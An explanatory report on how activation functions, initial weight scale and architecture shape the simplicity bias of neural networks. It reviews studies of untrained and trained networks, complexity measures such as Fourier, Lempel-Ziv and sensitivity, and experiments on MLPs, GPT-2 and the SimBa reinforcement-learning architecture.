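# How activation functions, initial weight scale and architecture change the simplicity bias of neural networks

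## Simplicity bias and the ways of measuring it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions rather than complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) call it well documented in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Interest in it comes from the puzzle of why trained networks often generalize, meaning they do well on inputs outside the training data. A modern network usually has far more parameters than training examples, so it can fit those examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give wrong answers on new inputs. A bias toward simple functions would help explain why networks generalize anyway, provided that the functions people want them to learn are themselves fairly simple.

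Simplicity bias can also do harm, because a network may rely on a simple cue that predicts the training labels almost as well as the intended feature does. The activation function, the size of the initial weights and the architecture affect how strong the bias is and, some evidence suggests, whether it exists at all.

### What a network computes

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers through a series of layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

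φ(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of weights, which multiply the inputs, and b is a list of constants called biases (unrelated to simplicity bias). The activation function φ then acts separately on each resulting number, which belongs to one unit of the layer. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

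The activation function has to be nonlinear. As the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, a stack of layers without a nonlinearity collapses into a single map of the form "weights times input plus a constant", however many layers it has. Four activation functions recur in research on simplicity bias:

| Activation | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | flat for negative z, a straight line for positive z |
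| tanh | (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z) | an S-curve between −1 and 1 |
| sine | sin(z) | an endless wave |
| Gaussian | e^(−z²) | a single bump around zero |

GELU, common in language models, is a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Multiplying the input z by ten makes ReLU's output ten times larger without changing its shape, but it turns tanh into something close to a step, narrows the Gaussian bump to a spike and makes sine oscillate ten times as fast. A constant that multiplies z inside the activation function has the same effect as larger weights and biases. For example, *Random Projection Neural Networks for Phase-Field Models* (2026) defines its sine activation as sin(πz), which is equivalent to plain sine with weights and biases about three times as large. Two papers that report the same weight scale may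 therefore describe different networks if they define the activation differently.

A network's initialization is the set of weights it starts with. Practitioners usually draw these weights at random from a distribution centred on zero, and the weight scale is the spread of that distribution. The standard reference point for this scale comes from *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010). In software libraries, it is called Glorot or Xavier initialization, after Xavier Glorot.

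The rule comes from a calculation about signals. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so Glorot and Bengio treated the network as linear at the start of training. A layer with n_in inputs, n_out outputs and weight variance v then multiplies the variance of the forward signal by n_in · v. It multiplies the variance of the gradient, the backward signal that training uses to adjust weights, by n_out · v. To keep the forward signal steady, v must equal 1/n_in, and to keep the gradient steady it must equal 1/n_out. Both can hold only if the layer has as many inputs as outputs, so Glorot and Bengio settled on a compromise:

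v = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so the rule of setting the weight variance to 2/(n_in + n_out) gives a = √6 / √(n_in + n_out). The older practice was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n for a layer with n inputs, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). In the linear approximation, if the layers have equal width, each one then cuts the signal's variance to a third, so five layers cut it to 1/243.

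Studies of simplicity bias take the Glorot rule as a baseline and often use weight scales far from it. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of networks with random weights, multiplies the Glorot range by an adjustable factor. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses Glorot weights in some experiments and a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 in others. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the Glorot standard deviation is 1/16, so a standard deviation of 10 is 160 times as large.

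### The prior over functions

A network with random weights already computes some function, though probably a useless one. Many different weight settings can produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, give the name parameter-function map to the rule that leads from the weights to the function. A probability distribution over weights, sent through this map, becomes a probability distribution over functions. That distribution is the prior over functions:

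P(f) = ∫ 1{the network with weights θ computes f} p(θ) dθ

The term in braces is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and p(θ) is the probability density of the initial weights. P(f) is thus the share of random draws that yield f. It depends on the architecture and the weight distribution, not on data or training.

For a small network, one can estimate P(f) by sampling weights and counting how often f appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for an MLP with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. The largest sample had 10^10 weight settings. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of finding any function twice in a sample of that size would be less than one in a billion billion. But some functions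 appeared many times, and the frequent ones were simple. Counting overestimates the rarest functions it finds, because a function that appears once in N draws gets an estimated probability of 1/N even if its true probability is much lower.

Even if P(f) is far higher for each simple function than for each complex one, a random network may still compute a complex function most of the time, because the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with their complexity K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore add up P(f) over all functions of a given complexity and call the result P(K). For P(K) to stay level, P(f) has to halve with every extra bit of complexity. A network can therefore be biased towards simple functions when measured by P(f) but not when measured by P(K).

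### Untrained and trained networks

Sampling untrained networks measures the simplicity bias without the effects of training, so only the architecture and the weight distribution can affect the result. However, the result may not apply to trained networks, which are the ones people use.

The alternative is to train networks and examine the functions they learn. Some researchers track how the function changes during training. This is how they found spectral bias, the tendency of training to fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts. Others measure the final function's complexity, or its accuracy on new inputs when the target is simple or complex by design. All these results mix the effect of the architecture with the effects of the data and the training method, which is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights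 to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

Bayes' rule offers a bridge between the two kinds of measurement. Imagine drawing random weights over and over until a network happens to fit the training set S perfectly. The probability of ending up with a function f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

if f fits the training set, and zero if it does not. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. If SGD landed on functions with these same probabilities, the prior would settle the matter and nobody would need to train anything to learn about the bias.

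*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared the probabilities under SGD with those under random draws, which it approximated, for a range of architectures and datasets. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found gaps in test accuracy between gradient descent and random sampling. It restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which made it feasible to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical random network that fitted them all scored 28.5% on new images, while gradient descent with the same architecture reached 58.7%. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed with more data in most of the paper's comparisons,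 though not in all.

Networks with two-valued weights trained on a few hundred images differ greatly from those used in practice, so the size of that gap may not carry over. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that training adds nothing of its own. A simplicity bias in untrained networks is a good reason to expect one after training, but trained networks have to be tested separately.

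### Three complexity measures

Measuring simplicity bias requires a number for how complex a function is. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, including low frequency, a small number of linear pieces and small variation across the input space. Most experiments that compare activations, weight scales and architectures use one of three measures.

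Fourier complexity suits functions of continuous inputs. Teney and colleagues feed a network with two inputs every point of a 64 × 64 grid, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. The 4,096 outputs form a grayscale picture. A Fourier transform then rewrites the picture as a sum of waves, where |F(k)| is the magnitude of the wave with frequency k and ‖k‖ is the size of that frequency regardless of direction. The measure is the average frequency, weighted by magnitude:

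C(f) = Σ |F(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |F(k)|

Suppose a function consists of a wave of frequency 1 with magnitude 3 and a wave of frequency 9 with magnitude 1. Its complexity is (3 · 1 + 1 · 9) / 4 = 3. A single wave of frequency 3 has the same complexity, although it looks quite different. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but report that the magnitudes in their random networks always had a single peak, which makes the average a fair summary for those networks. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they use the measure only on networks with two inputs.

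Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity works on any list of outputs. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which no algorithm can compute in general. A Lempel-Ziv compressor reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each one the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. These words make up its dictionary, and a regular string needs few of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues list a Boolean function's outputs on all inputs, in numerical order, and score the resulting string x of length n as

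K(x) = log₂(n) · (N(x) + N(x reversed)) / 2

where N is the number of words. A constant string simply gets log₂(n). With seven input bits n is 128 and log₂(n) is 7, so a constant function scores 7. The function that copies the last input bit gives the string 0101…01. It breaks into three words (a 0, a 1, and then everything else, which only repeats what came before) and scores 21. A string of 128 coin flips typically scores well above 100.

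Teney and colleagues round continuous network outputs to ten levels and use the size of the LZ dictionary as the measure. LZ complexity captures regularity that a count of ones and zeros would miss, such as the repetition in 0101…01, which has equal numbers of both. It misses any regularity that does not show up as repetition. For example, the digits of π have high LZ complexity, though a short program can print them.

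Sensitivity applies to Boolean functions, those that take a string of n bits and return one of two values. Bhattamishra and colleagues use these definitions:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which flipping bit i of x changes f(x)

s(f) = the average of s(f, x) over all 2^n inputs

S(f) = s(f) / n

The normalized sensitivity S(f) is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. It lies between 0 and 1 and can be compared across input lengths. For inputs longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimate it from a sample of 10,000 strings.

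Functions of three bits can differ in how often flipping one input bit changes the output. Parity depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so every flip changes it. Majority returns the more common bit value, so no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, while two of the three possible flips change it at each of the other six inputs. A function that copies the first bit changes only when that bit is flipped.

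| Function of three bits | Flips that matter at 000 and 111 | Flips that matter at the other six inputs | s(f) | S(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) describe a geometric way to check these values. The eight inputs are the corners of a cube, and each edge joins two inputs that differ in one bit. Average sensitivity is n times the share of edges whose two ends get different outputs. Majority gives different outputs at the ends of 6 of the 12 edges, so its average sensitivity is 3 × 6/12 = 1.5.

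The three measures usually agree on which functions are complex. Teney and colleagues found that Fourier and LZ complexity rise and fall together across their random networks, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlated with several other measures. But the measures can disagree widely. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity but low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can compute it. A claim that one network is simpler than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

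### What no bias would look like

Bias has to be measured against a baseline, and the natural one is a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions. For Boolean functions, this means choosing each input's output by a coin flip. Two inputs that differ in one bit then get different outputs with probability 1/2, so normalized sensitivity averages 1/2. It usually stays very close to that average because there are many such pairs of inputs. The standard deviation is about 0.024 for seven bits and about 0.00015 for twenty. If random networks of some architecture mostly have a sensitivity of 0.1 or 0.2 on twenty-bit inputs, they are far from a uniform sample. Sensitivity is less informative on very short inputs. The majority function is orderly, yet its sensitivity is exactly 1/2 on three bits, compared with about 0.18 on 21 bits.

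With continuous inputs, a network without simplicity bias produces pictures that look like white noise. Teney and colleagues built such a network with one hidden layer of sine units. Its input weights are fixed, with one unit for each frequency, so random output weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. This noise has a Fourier complexity of about 25 on their grid, where the highest measurable frequency is about 45 (they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1).

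A network like this is no use for prediction. Teney and colleagues trained it on some of the pixels of a photograph, and it matched those pixels perfectly, but its output everywhere else was essentially random. Mingard and colleagues give a similar example with Boolean functions of seven bits. Once 64 of the 128 outputs are known, 2^64 functions remain possible, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance on the other 64 outputs. A learner therefore needs some bias to generalize, but that bias need not favor simplicity. The functions that an architecture produces with random weights may cluster around a low, medium or high level of complexity, called its preferred complexity. Teney and colleagues report that this level varies with the activation function.

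### Convolution, recurrence and attention

The MLP treats its input as an unstructured list. Three other designs build in assumptions about how the parts of an input are related.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each output depends on one small patch of the image. If an object in the image moves a few pixels, the layer's response moves with it. Because every position uses the same weights, the layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. The networks of Pakman and colleagues begin with six filters of 3 × 3 weights on a 28 × 28 image, so 54 weights produce 4,704 outputs. A fully connected layer with as many inputs and outputs would need about 3.7 million. Units in later layers combine neighbouring patches and so depend on larger areas of the image.

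A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at each step and carrying a list of numbers, its state, to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second list, the cell, along with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current item and the previous state. At each step, the new cell equals the old cell times a "forget" gate, plus new content times an "input" gate. An "output" gate then sets how much of the cell enters the state. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, the cell can hold a value unchanged over many steps. Anything the network retains about an early item has to pass through every later step. This suits parity, which requires storing only one bit and flipping it at each 1.

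Attention, the central operation of the transformer, lets every position in a sequence draw on other positions directly. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each item. For each position, it multiplies the query with every key to get scores, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The weights depend on the input, so the same layer can combine different positions for different sequences. A weighted average ignores order, so transformers usually add information about position to each item. A full transformer alternates attention with small MLPs that act on each position separately. It also adds each block's input to its output (a residual connection) and rescales the numbers at each position to a standard mean and spread (layer normalization). To classify a bit string, Bhattamishra and colleagues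 add a special marker to the string and read the answer from the output at the marker's position.

An experimenter can test how much the activation function, initial weight scale and architecture each affect simplicity bias by changing them and measuring the complexity of the resulting functions, before or after training.

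## Activation, depth and weight size in untrained networks

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues varied the activation function, depth and weight scale of untrained MLPs and measured the complexity of the functions they compute. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units computed functions that ranged from simple to very complex, depending on depth and weight scale. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from common components such as ReLU and is not inherent to neural networks.

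### The design of the experiment

Each network has two inputs and one output, so its function can be shown as an image on the 64 × 64 grid described above. Teney and colleagues draw each weight uniformly from the Glorot range multiplied by a factor α, the weight scale, and always draw the biases uniformly between −1 and 1. Other weight distributions, including Gaussian and long-tailed ones, gave similar results.

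Besides Fourier and LZ complexity, the study uses a measure based on the Chebyshev polynomials, T_n(x) = cos(n · arccos x), which begin 1, x, 2x² − 1 and swing between −1 and 1 more often as n grows. The researchers write each picture as a weighted sum of these polynomials and take the average order n, weighted by the size of the coefficients. This provides a check on the Fourier measure, which treats a picture as if it repeated beyond its edges. A steady slope from dark to light has Chebyshev order 1, but under the Fourier measure it appears to have a sudden jump at the edge.

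The measures agreed closely. Heatmaps of LZ complexity across depths and weight scales looked nearly identical to the Fourier ones, Teney and colleagues report.

### Results by activation function

The study covers seven activation functions, including two not yet introduced in this report. Swish multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). SELU is a straight line for positive z and levels off exponentially for negative z. The study's Gaussian is e^(−z²/2), slightly wider than the e^(−z²) given earlier.

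| Activation | Range of α | Complexity as depth and α increase |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 to 10 | stays low |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | 1 to 10 | low, rises slightly |
| tanh | 1 to 50 | rises steeply |
| Gaussian | 1 to 30 | rises steeply |
| sine | 1 to 20 | rises steeply |

The complexity of ReLU networks with the same settings hardly varied between random draws of the weights. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that a random draw almost never produces. Gradient descent can find such weights when fitting the training data requires them.

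The ranges of α in the table differ, so the published heatmaps show the activations at different weight scales. The largest tanh weights are five times the largest ReLU weights. The mathematics below suggests that ReLU would stay simple at α = 50 too, so the main contrast holds. Most of these scales are also larger than practitioners use for initialization. Teney and colleagues defend them by arguing that training can produce similarly large signals inside a network.

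The heatmaps show the average complexity of each architecture's networks, not the probability P(f) of any single function. Tanh networks with high average complexity could therefore still be biased towards simple functions when measured by P(f).

Width had no effect on the typical complexity of a network with random weights. Teney and colleagues explain that the contributions of a layer's units average out to something that does not depend on how many units there are. Adding units does increase what a network can represent after training.

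### Why ReLU is insensitive to weight scale

For any positive number a,

ReLU(a · z) = a · ReLU(z)

Take a ReLU network with L hidden layers and multiply all its weights by a. If the biases of the first layer also grow by a factor of a, that layer's outputs become a times as large and otherwise stay the same. The next layer multiplies these larger numbers by larger weights, so its weighted sums grow by a², and its biases have to grow by a² to match. In general, the biases of layer l have to grow by a^l. The output of the whole network is then

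f_new(x) = a^(L+1) · f(x)

Multiplying the outputs by a^(L+1) increases their contrast but keeps their pattern. Fourier complexity does not change, because the factor cancels from its numerator and denominator. LZ complexity does not change either, because it rounds the outputs to ten levels spread over their range.

In the experiment, however, the biases stay between −1 and 1 while the weights grow. By the same rule, this gives the same picture as keeping the weights fixed and dividing the biases of layer l by a^l. Larger weights in a ReLU network therefore have the same effect as smaller biases, and Teney and colleagues found that the size of the biases does not affect complexity.

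The pattern still changes as α grows. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit creases the function along the line w · x + b = 0, which lies at a distance |b| / ‖w‖ from the centre of the square. With 64 hidden units and α = 1, this distance is typically about 2, so most creases miss the square, whose corners are only 1.4 from the centre. At α = 10 the distance is typically 0.2, and most creases cross the square. As α grows further, the creases all approach the centre and the pattern settles. The function's complexity levels off because the function is then linear along every ray from the centre and never has more creases than units.

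GELU does not obey the scaling rule exactly. It satisfies

GELU(a · z) = a · z · Φ(a · z)

where Φ is the normal probability from GELU's definition. When a is small, Φ(a · z) is close to 1/2 and the unit is almost linear. When a is large, Φ(a · z) is close to 0 for negative z and to 1 for positive z, which makes the unit a ReLU. Larger weights thus turn a nearly linear network into a ReLU network, which is still simple. Swish and SELU also approach ReLU, up to a constant factor, when their inputs are large. This explains why complexity rises only slightly for all three.

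### Why sine, tanh and Gaussian networks are sensitive

Multiplying a sine unit's weights by a gives sin(a · w · x + b), which fits a times as many waves into the same square. Depth compounds the effect when the weights are large. For hidden layers of 64 units and α = 20, a rough calculation gives about one wave across the square for a typical unit in the first layer, 16 in the second and more than 200 in the third, though the grid can display at most 32. At α = 1, the same calculation gives less than a tenth of a wave in each layer, so the picture is close to a plain slope. A sine network can therefore be as simple as a ReLU network if its weights are small.

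In both kinds of network, multiplying the weights by *a* makes the function steeper by roughly a factor of *a* per layer. In a ReLU network, the output range grows just as fast, so the function's graph looks the same apart from its vertical scale. Sine, tanh and Gaussian units keep their outputs within fixed limits, so a steeper unit reaches those limits sooner and then levels off or turns back.

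As the weights grow, tanh approaches a step function that jumps from −1 to 1. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses random networks with step activations, using an infinite-width approximation. The boundary of the region where the output of these networks exceeds a given threshold is a fractal, meaning that it is rough at every level of magnification. In random ReLU networks, the boundary is not fractal.

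Teney and colleagues relied on simulation and left the mathematical analysis to others. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the effect of depth for infinitely wide networks whose inputs lie on a sphere. They set the weights so that the signal has a variance of 1 in every layer. The effect of depth then depends on a single number. For networks without biases, it is

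g = (average of φ′(z)²) / (average of φ(z)²)

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a standard normal variable. Each layer multiplies the variance of the function's slope by about g. If g is below 1, a deeper network is flatter. If g is above 1, its slopes grow exponentially with depth. The value g = 1 separates the ordered regime, in which a deep random network brings nearby inputs together, from the chaotic regime, in which it drives them apart.

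ReLU has g = 1 because its average squared slope and average squared output are both 1/2. The slope is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that in this case the function approaches a constant as depth increases, but its slopes do not vanish. They interpret this as a low-frequency function with isolated spikes. In numerical experiments, they found that a few frequencies carry at least 99% of a ReLU network's variance at any depth.

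For tanh, g is above 1. For sin(a · z), the formula gives g = a² / tanh(a²), which is about 1.3 at a = 1 and 9 at a = 3. For the Gaussian e^(−(a·z)²/2), g rises above 1 when a exceeds about 1.55.

The theory supports the simulations for ReLU, tanh and sine. For the Gaussian, it adds an exception, since a deeper network is simpler below that threshold. Depth therefore does not always raise complexity, even for an activation that is sensitive to depth.

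### Normalization, residual connections and gating

Teney and colleagues also added three components to their MLPs, one at a time. In the formulas below, z = Wx + b is the layer's usual weighted sum, z′ = W′x + b′ is a second sum with its own weights, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

| Component | Output of the layer | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | φ((z − mean of z) / std of z) | no longer depends on weight scale |
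| Residual connection | z + φ(z) | among the lowest levels, at any depth |
| Multiplicative gating | φ(z) ⊙ σ(z′) | higher, more so with depth and large weights |

Layer normalization cancels the weight scale. If z becomes a times as large, so do its mean and standard deviation, and the normalized value stays the same. The cancellation is exact only if the biases grow by the same factor, but as with ReLU, fixed biases matter less as the weights grow. Practical versions multiply the normalized values by a learnable factor that starts at 1. This factor is applied after normalization, so it isn't cancelled and can have the same effect as large weights in a network without normalization. For activations with some sensitivity to scale, such as GELU, Teney and colleagues interpret the factor as a single number through which training can shift a network's complexity.

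The residual connection lowered complexity for every activation. Teney and colleagues explain that it lets signals bypass the stack of nonlinear functions. With bounded activations, large weights also help lower complexity. The connection adds z to φ(z), and z grows with the weights while φ(z) stays between −1 and 1, so the oscillating part becomes a smaller share of the sum. This depends on the connection starting after the weights. In a transformer it starts before them, giving something like x + W₂φ(W₁x). Larger weights then strengthen the nonlinear part relative to x, so the finding may not carry over to transformers with large weights.

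Gating raised complexity even in ReLU networks. When two waves are multiplied, the result contains their sum frequency:

sin(p) · sin(q) = ½ cos(p − q) − ½ cos(p + q)

Several gated layers can therefore build up high frequencies quickly. Gating also breaks the scaling rule that keeps weight size from affecting ReLU's simplicity bias, because σ(a · z′) changes gradually when a is small and is nearly a step function when a is large. Attention multiplies signals too, since both its weights and its values depend on the input. Teney and colleagues suggest that attention raises complexity in transformers, while GELU, layer normalization and residual connections offset this by lowering it.

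### A network without a frequency bias

The one-layer sine network from the previous section, which Teney and colleagues built to treat all frequencies alike, computes

f(x) = Σ m_k · sin(k · x + p_k)

The sum runs over the frequencies k that the grid can represent. Training can adjust the magnitudes m_k and phases p_k, which start at random values, but the frequencies are fixed. Larger magnitudes only add contrast, so the picture is equally noisy at every weight scale.

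This structure explains why the network could not predict the missing pixels of a photograph, even after training on 40% of the photograph's pixels. If training brightens one pixel by adjusting all frequencies equally, the waves reinforce each other at that pixel and cancel at every other point of the grid, so the neighbouring pixels don't change. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each unit contributes to the output over a whole region, so fitting one pixel also changes its neighbours.

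This network shows that gradient descent does not produce simple functions in every architecture, since it was trained like any other MLP. The noise comes from the fixed input weights, which give high and low frequencies equal influence. The example does not show that sine units cause the noise, because sine networks with small weights are simple.

### Untrained language models

The pictures come from small networks with two inputs. To see whether the same components matter in a transformer, Teney and colleagues tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For each test, the researchers drew new random weights from GPT-2's default distribution, gave the model one random token and generated 100 more tokens by always picking the most probable one (greedy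 decoding). They averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 such sequences.

The default model, with GELU units and 12 blocks, produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. With Gaussian units, complexity started low but rose above that of most other activations as Teney and colleagues increased the scaling factor in layer normalization. Greater depth magnified these differences. The activations ranked in broadly the same order as in the MLPs, although SELU behaved more like tanh here. The researchers could not explain plateaus in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine.

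Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested untrained GPT-2 models on binary sequences. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. They generated a million ten-token sequences, each from a model with new random weights. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The untrained models also predicted the next token in simple sequences better than chance.

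With longer sequences the effect was tiny. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each model and compared their average complexity with that of coin flips:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

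With so many samples, the difference between coin flips and untrained models is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only about 1% of the difference between coin flips and the smallest trained model. On this measure, nearly all the simplicity of GPT-2's output comes from training on text, which is full of regularities.

Even the small difference has more than one possible explanation. When a random sequence scores below 100, it is mainly because its last few tokens happen to match its first few. If a model with random weights chooses one of the two tokens more often than the other, such matches become more common and average complexity falls. This preference would make 0000000000 more common than under coin flips, but 0101010101 rarer. Comparing the frequencies of those two sequences would help distinguish a preference for one token from a preference for patterns.

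### Whether repetitive output shows a simple function

The MLP experiments measure the complexity of the function itself, which for a language model would be the function from a context to the next token. The GPT-2 experiments instead measure the complexity of generated text. Teney and colleagues reason that a simple function should produce many repetitions, and that repetitive sequences compress well. The test relies on the reverse inference, from repetitive output to a simple function, which is less reliable.

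A model that generates the same token 100 times may be computing a constant function, which returns that token for every context. It may also be copying the last token it read, in which case a different starting token would give a different sequence. Or it may be computing a complicated function that happens to return that token in these 100 contexts but not in others. Constant functions and copying are both simple to describe, but copying is more sensitive to the input because its output changes whenever the last token changes.

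Repetition is evidence that the function is not completely arbitrary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and if each next token were an arbitrary choice, the chance of any token appearing twice in a sequence of 100 would be only about 9%. It is unclear which kind of simplicity the repetition reflects.

There is evidence that some untrained transformers are biased toward constant output. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random sequences to untrained transformers and recorded the top prediction for each. In a GPT-2 variant with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for up to 10.2% of inputs. Which token it was depended on the random weights. But in a small LLaMA-2-style model, no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of inputs.

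Li and colleagues trace the preference to asymmetric activation functions. ReLU never returns a negative number, so its outputs have a positive average, and the signals from unrelated inputs come to share a component. In a simplified network without normalization or residual connections, the signals from two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine similarity (a measure of alignment) of 1/π, about 0.32, after one ReLU layer, and this approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, it stays at 0. Attention alone created almost no similarity, but it amplified the similarity that the MLP layers created. The average similarity was 0.25 in a 12-layer model without attention and 0.46 in the full model.

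This could explain why GPT-2 produces simpler sequences with ReLU than with tanh. It is compatible with a simplicity bias, because a function that gives similar outputs for all inputs is simple. But this explanation depends on the activation function's average, whereas the explanation for MLPs depends on how the activation function responds to scaling. The fact that activation functions rank in the same order in MLPs and GPT-2 is therefore weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it first appears.

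Copying may also explain some of the repetition. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) reports that the internal signals of trained language models stay close to the current input token until late in the network. Residual connections carry that token's vector forward, and many models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. An untrained GPT-2 already has both features, so it may give its highest score to the token it has just read. Greedy decoding would then repeat that token. Rerunning the test with separate input and output tables would show how much of the repetition comes from copying.

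Greedy decoding also exaggerates small preferences, because it always picks the most probable token, even if the others are almost as probable. A model that gives every token nearly the same probability can still produce a perfectly repetitive sequence.

### Designing networks by their initial complexity

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, put these findings to use in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Larger networks had often performed worse in this field. The researchers suspected overfitting and looked for an architecture with a stronger simplicity bias. They scored each candidate by its Fourier complexity C before training:

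simplicity score = average of 1 / C(f) over 100 random initializations

The SimBa architecture rescales each input by its running mean and variance, passes it through residual blocks of the form x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)), and normalizes once more before the output layer. On simulated humanoid and dog control tasks, adding residual connections to a plain MLP raised the average total reward by 50 points, adding layer normalization raised it by 150, and using all the components together raised it by 550. Enlarging the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters made the plain MLP worse on the humanoid tasks but improved SimBa. Widening the part of the network that estimates future reward generally helped more than deepening it, which fits the finding that depth, unlike width, can raise complexity.

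Across 12 architectures, the correlation between simplicity score and reward was 0.54, and among the architectures that used the input rescaling it was 0.79. Eight of the 12 are partial versions of SimBa, so they are far from independent. Residual connections and layer normalization also make training more stable, which could raise rewards independently of simplicity.

Removing the input rescaling raised the simplicity score but lowered the reward. Lee and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in their measure, which spreads test inputs evenly over a square from −100 to 100, whereas the rescaling is meant for the uneven inputs of real tasks. If so, the score depends on the choice of test inputs as well as on the network. This also applies to *Neural Redshift*, which uses a square from −1 to 1. For a sine network, inputs 100 times larger have the same effect as first-layer weights 100 times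 larger.

### What random sampling leaves out

Because this work samples random weights, it cannot detect a bias that training adds. Teney and colleagues accept that gradient descent may have biases of its own, but argue that it is not needed for generalization. Earlier researchers had drawn random weights, kept the networks that fit the training data, and found that these generalized well. Teney and colleagues report that the result holds with a different loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors, but not when they replace the MLP with their network that has no frequency bias. The experiment used no gradient descent, so the difference came from the architecture.

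Other experiments testing the volume hypothesis give conflicting results on how well randomly sampled networks perform. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a version of the hypothesis in which the volume that networks occupy in weight space is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which ones gradient descent produces. Pakman and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with much larger training sets and found that, in many tasks, most of the volume that fitted the data contained networks that generalized at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict to the amount of data, which agrees with the narrowing gap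 in their own experiments.

*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* notes that training can change the geometry of a network's function. Random ReLU networks have regular boundaries, but fractal boundaries appear under the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained in the lazy regime, where they stay close to a fixed model that is linear in their weights.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that learns a table of numbers as a product of several smaller tables. They proved that drawing random weights until they fit the data generalizes worse as width increases, and that it can do worse than gradient descent. It generalizes better as depth increases. *Neural Redshift* found that width had no effect on the complexity of untrained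 networks, and that depth either had no effect or raised it. The two results do not contradict each other, because matrix factorization is a much simpler setting than an MLP, but they make it risky to predict how well a network will generalize using only its complexity before training.

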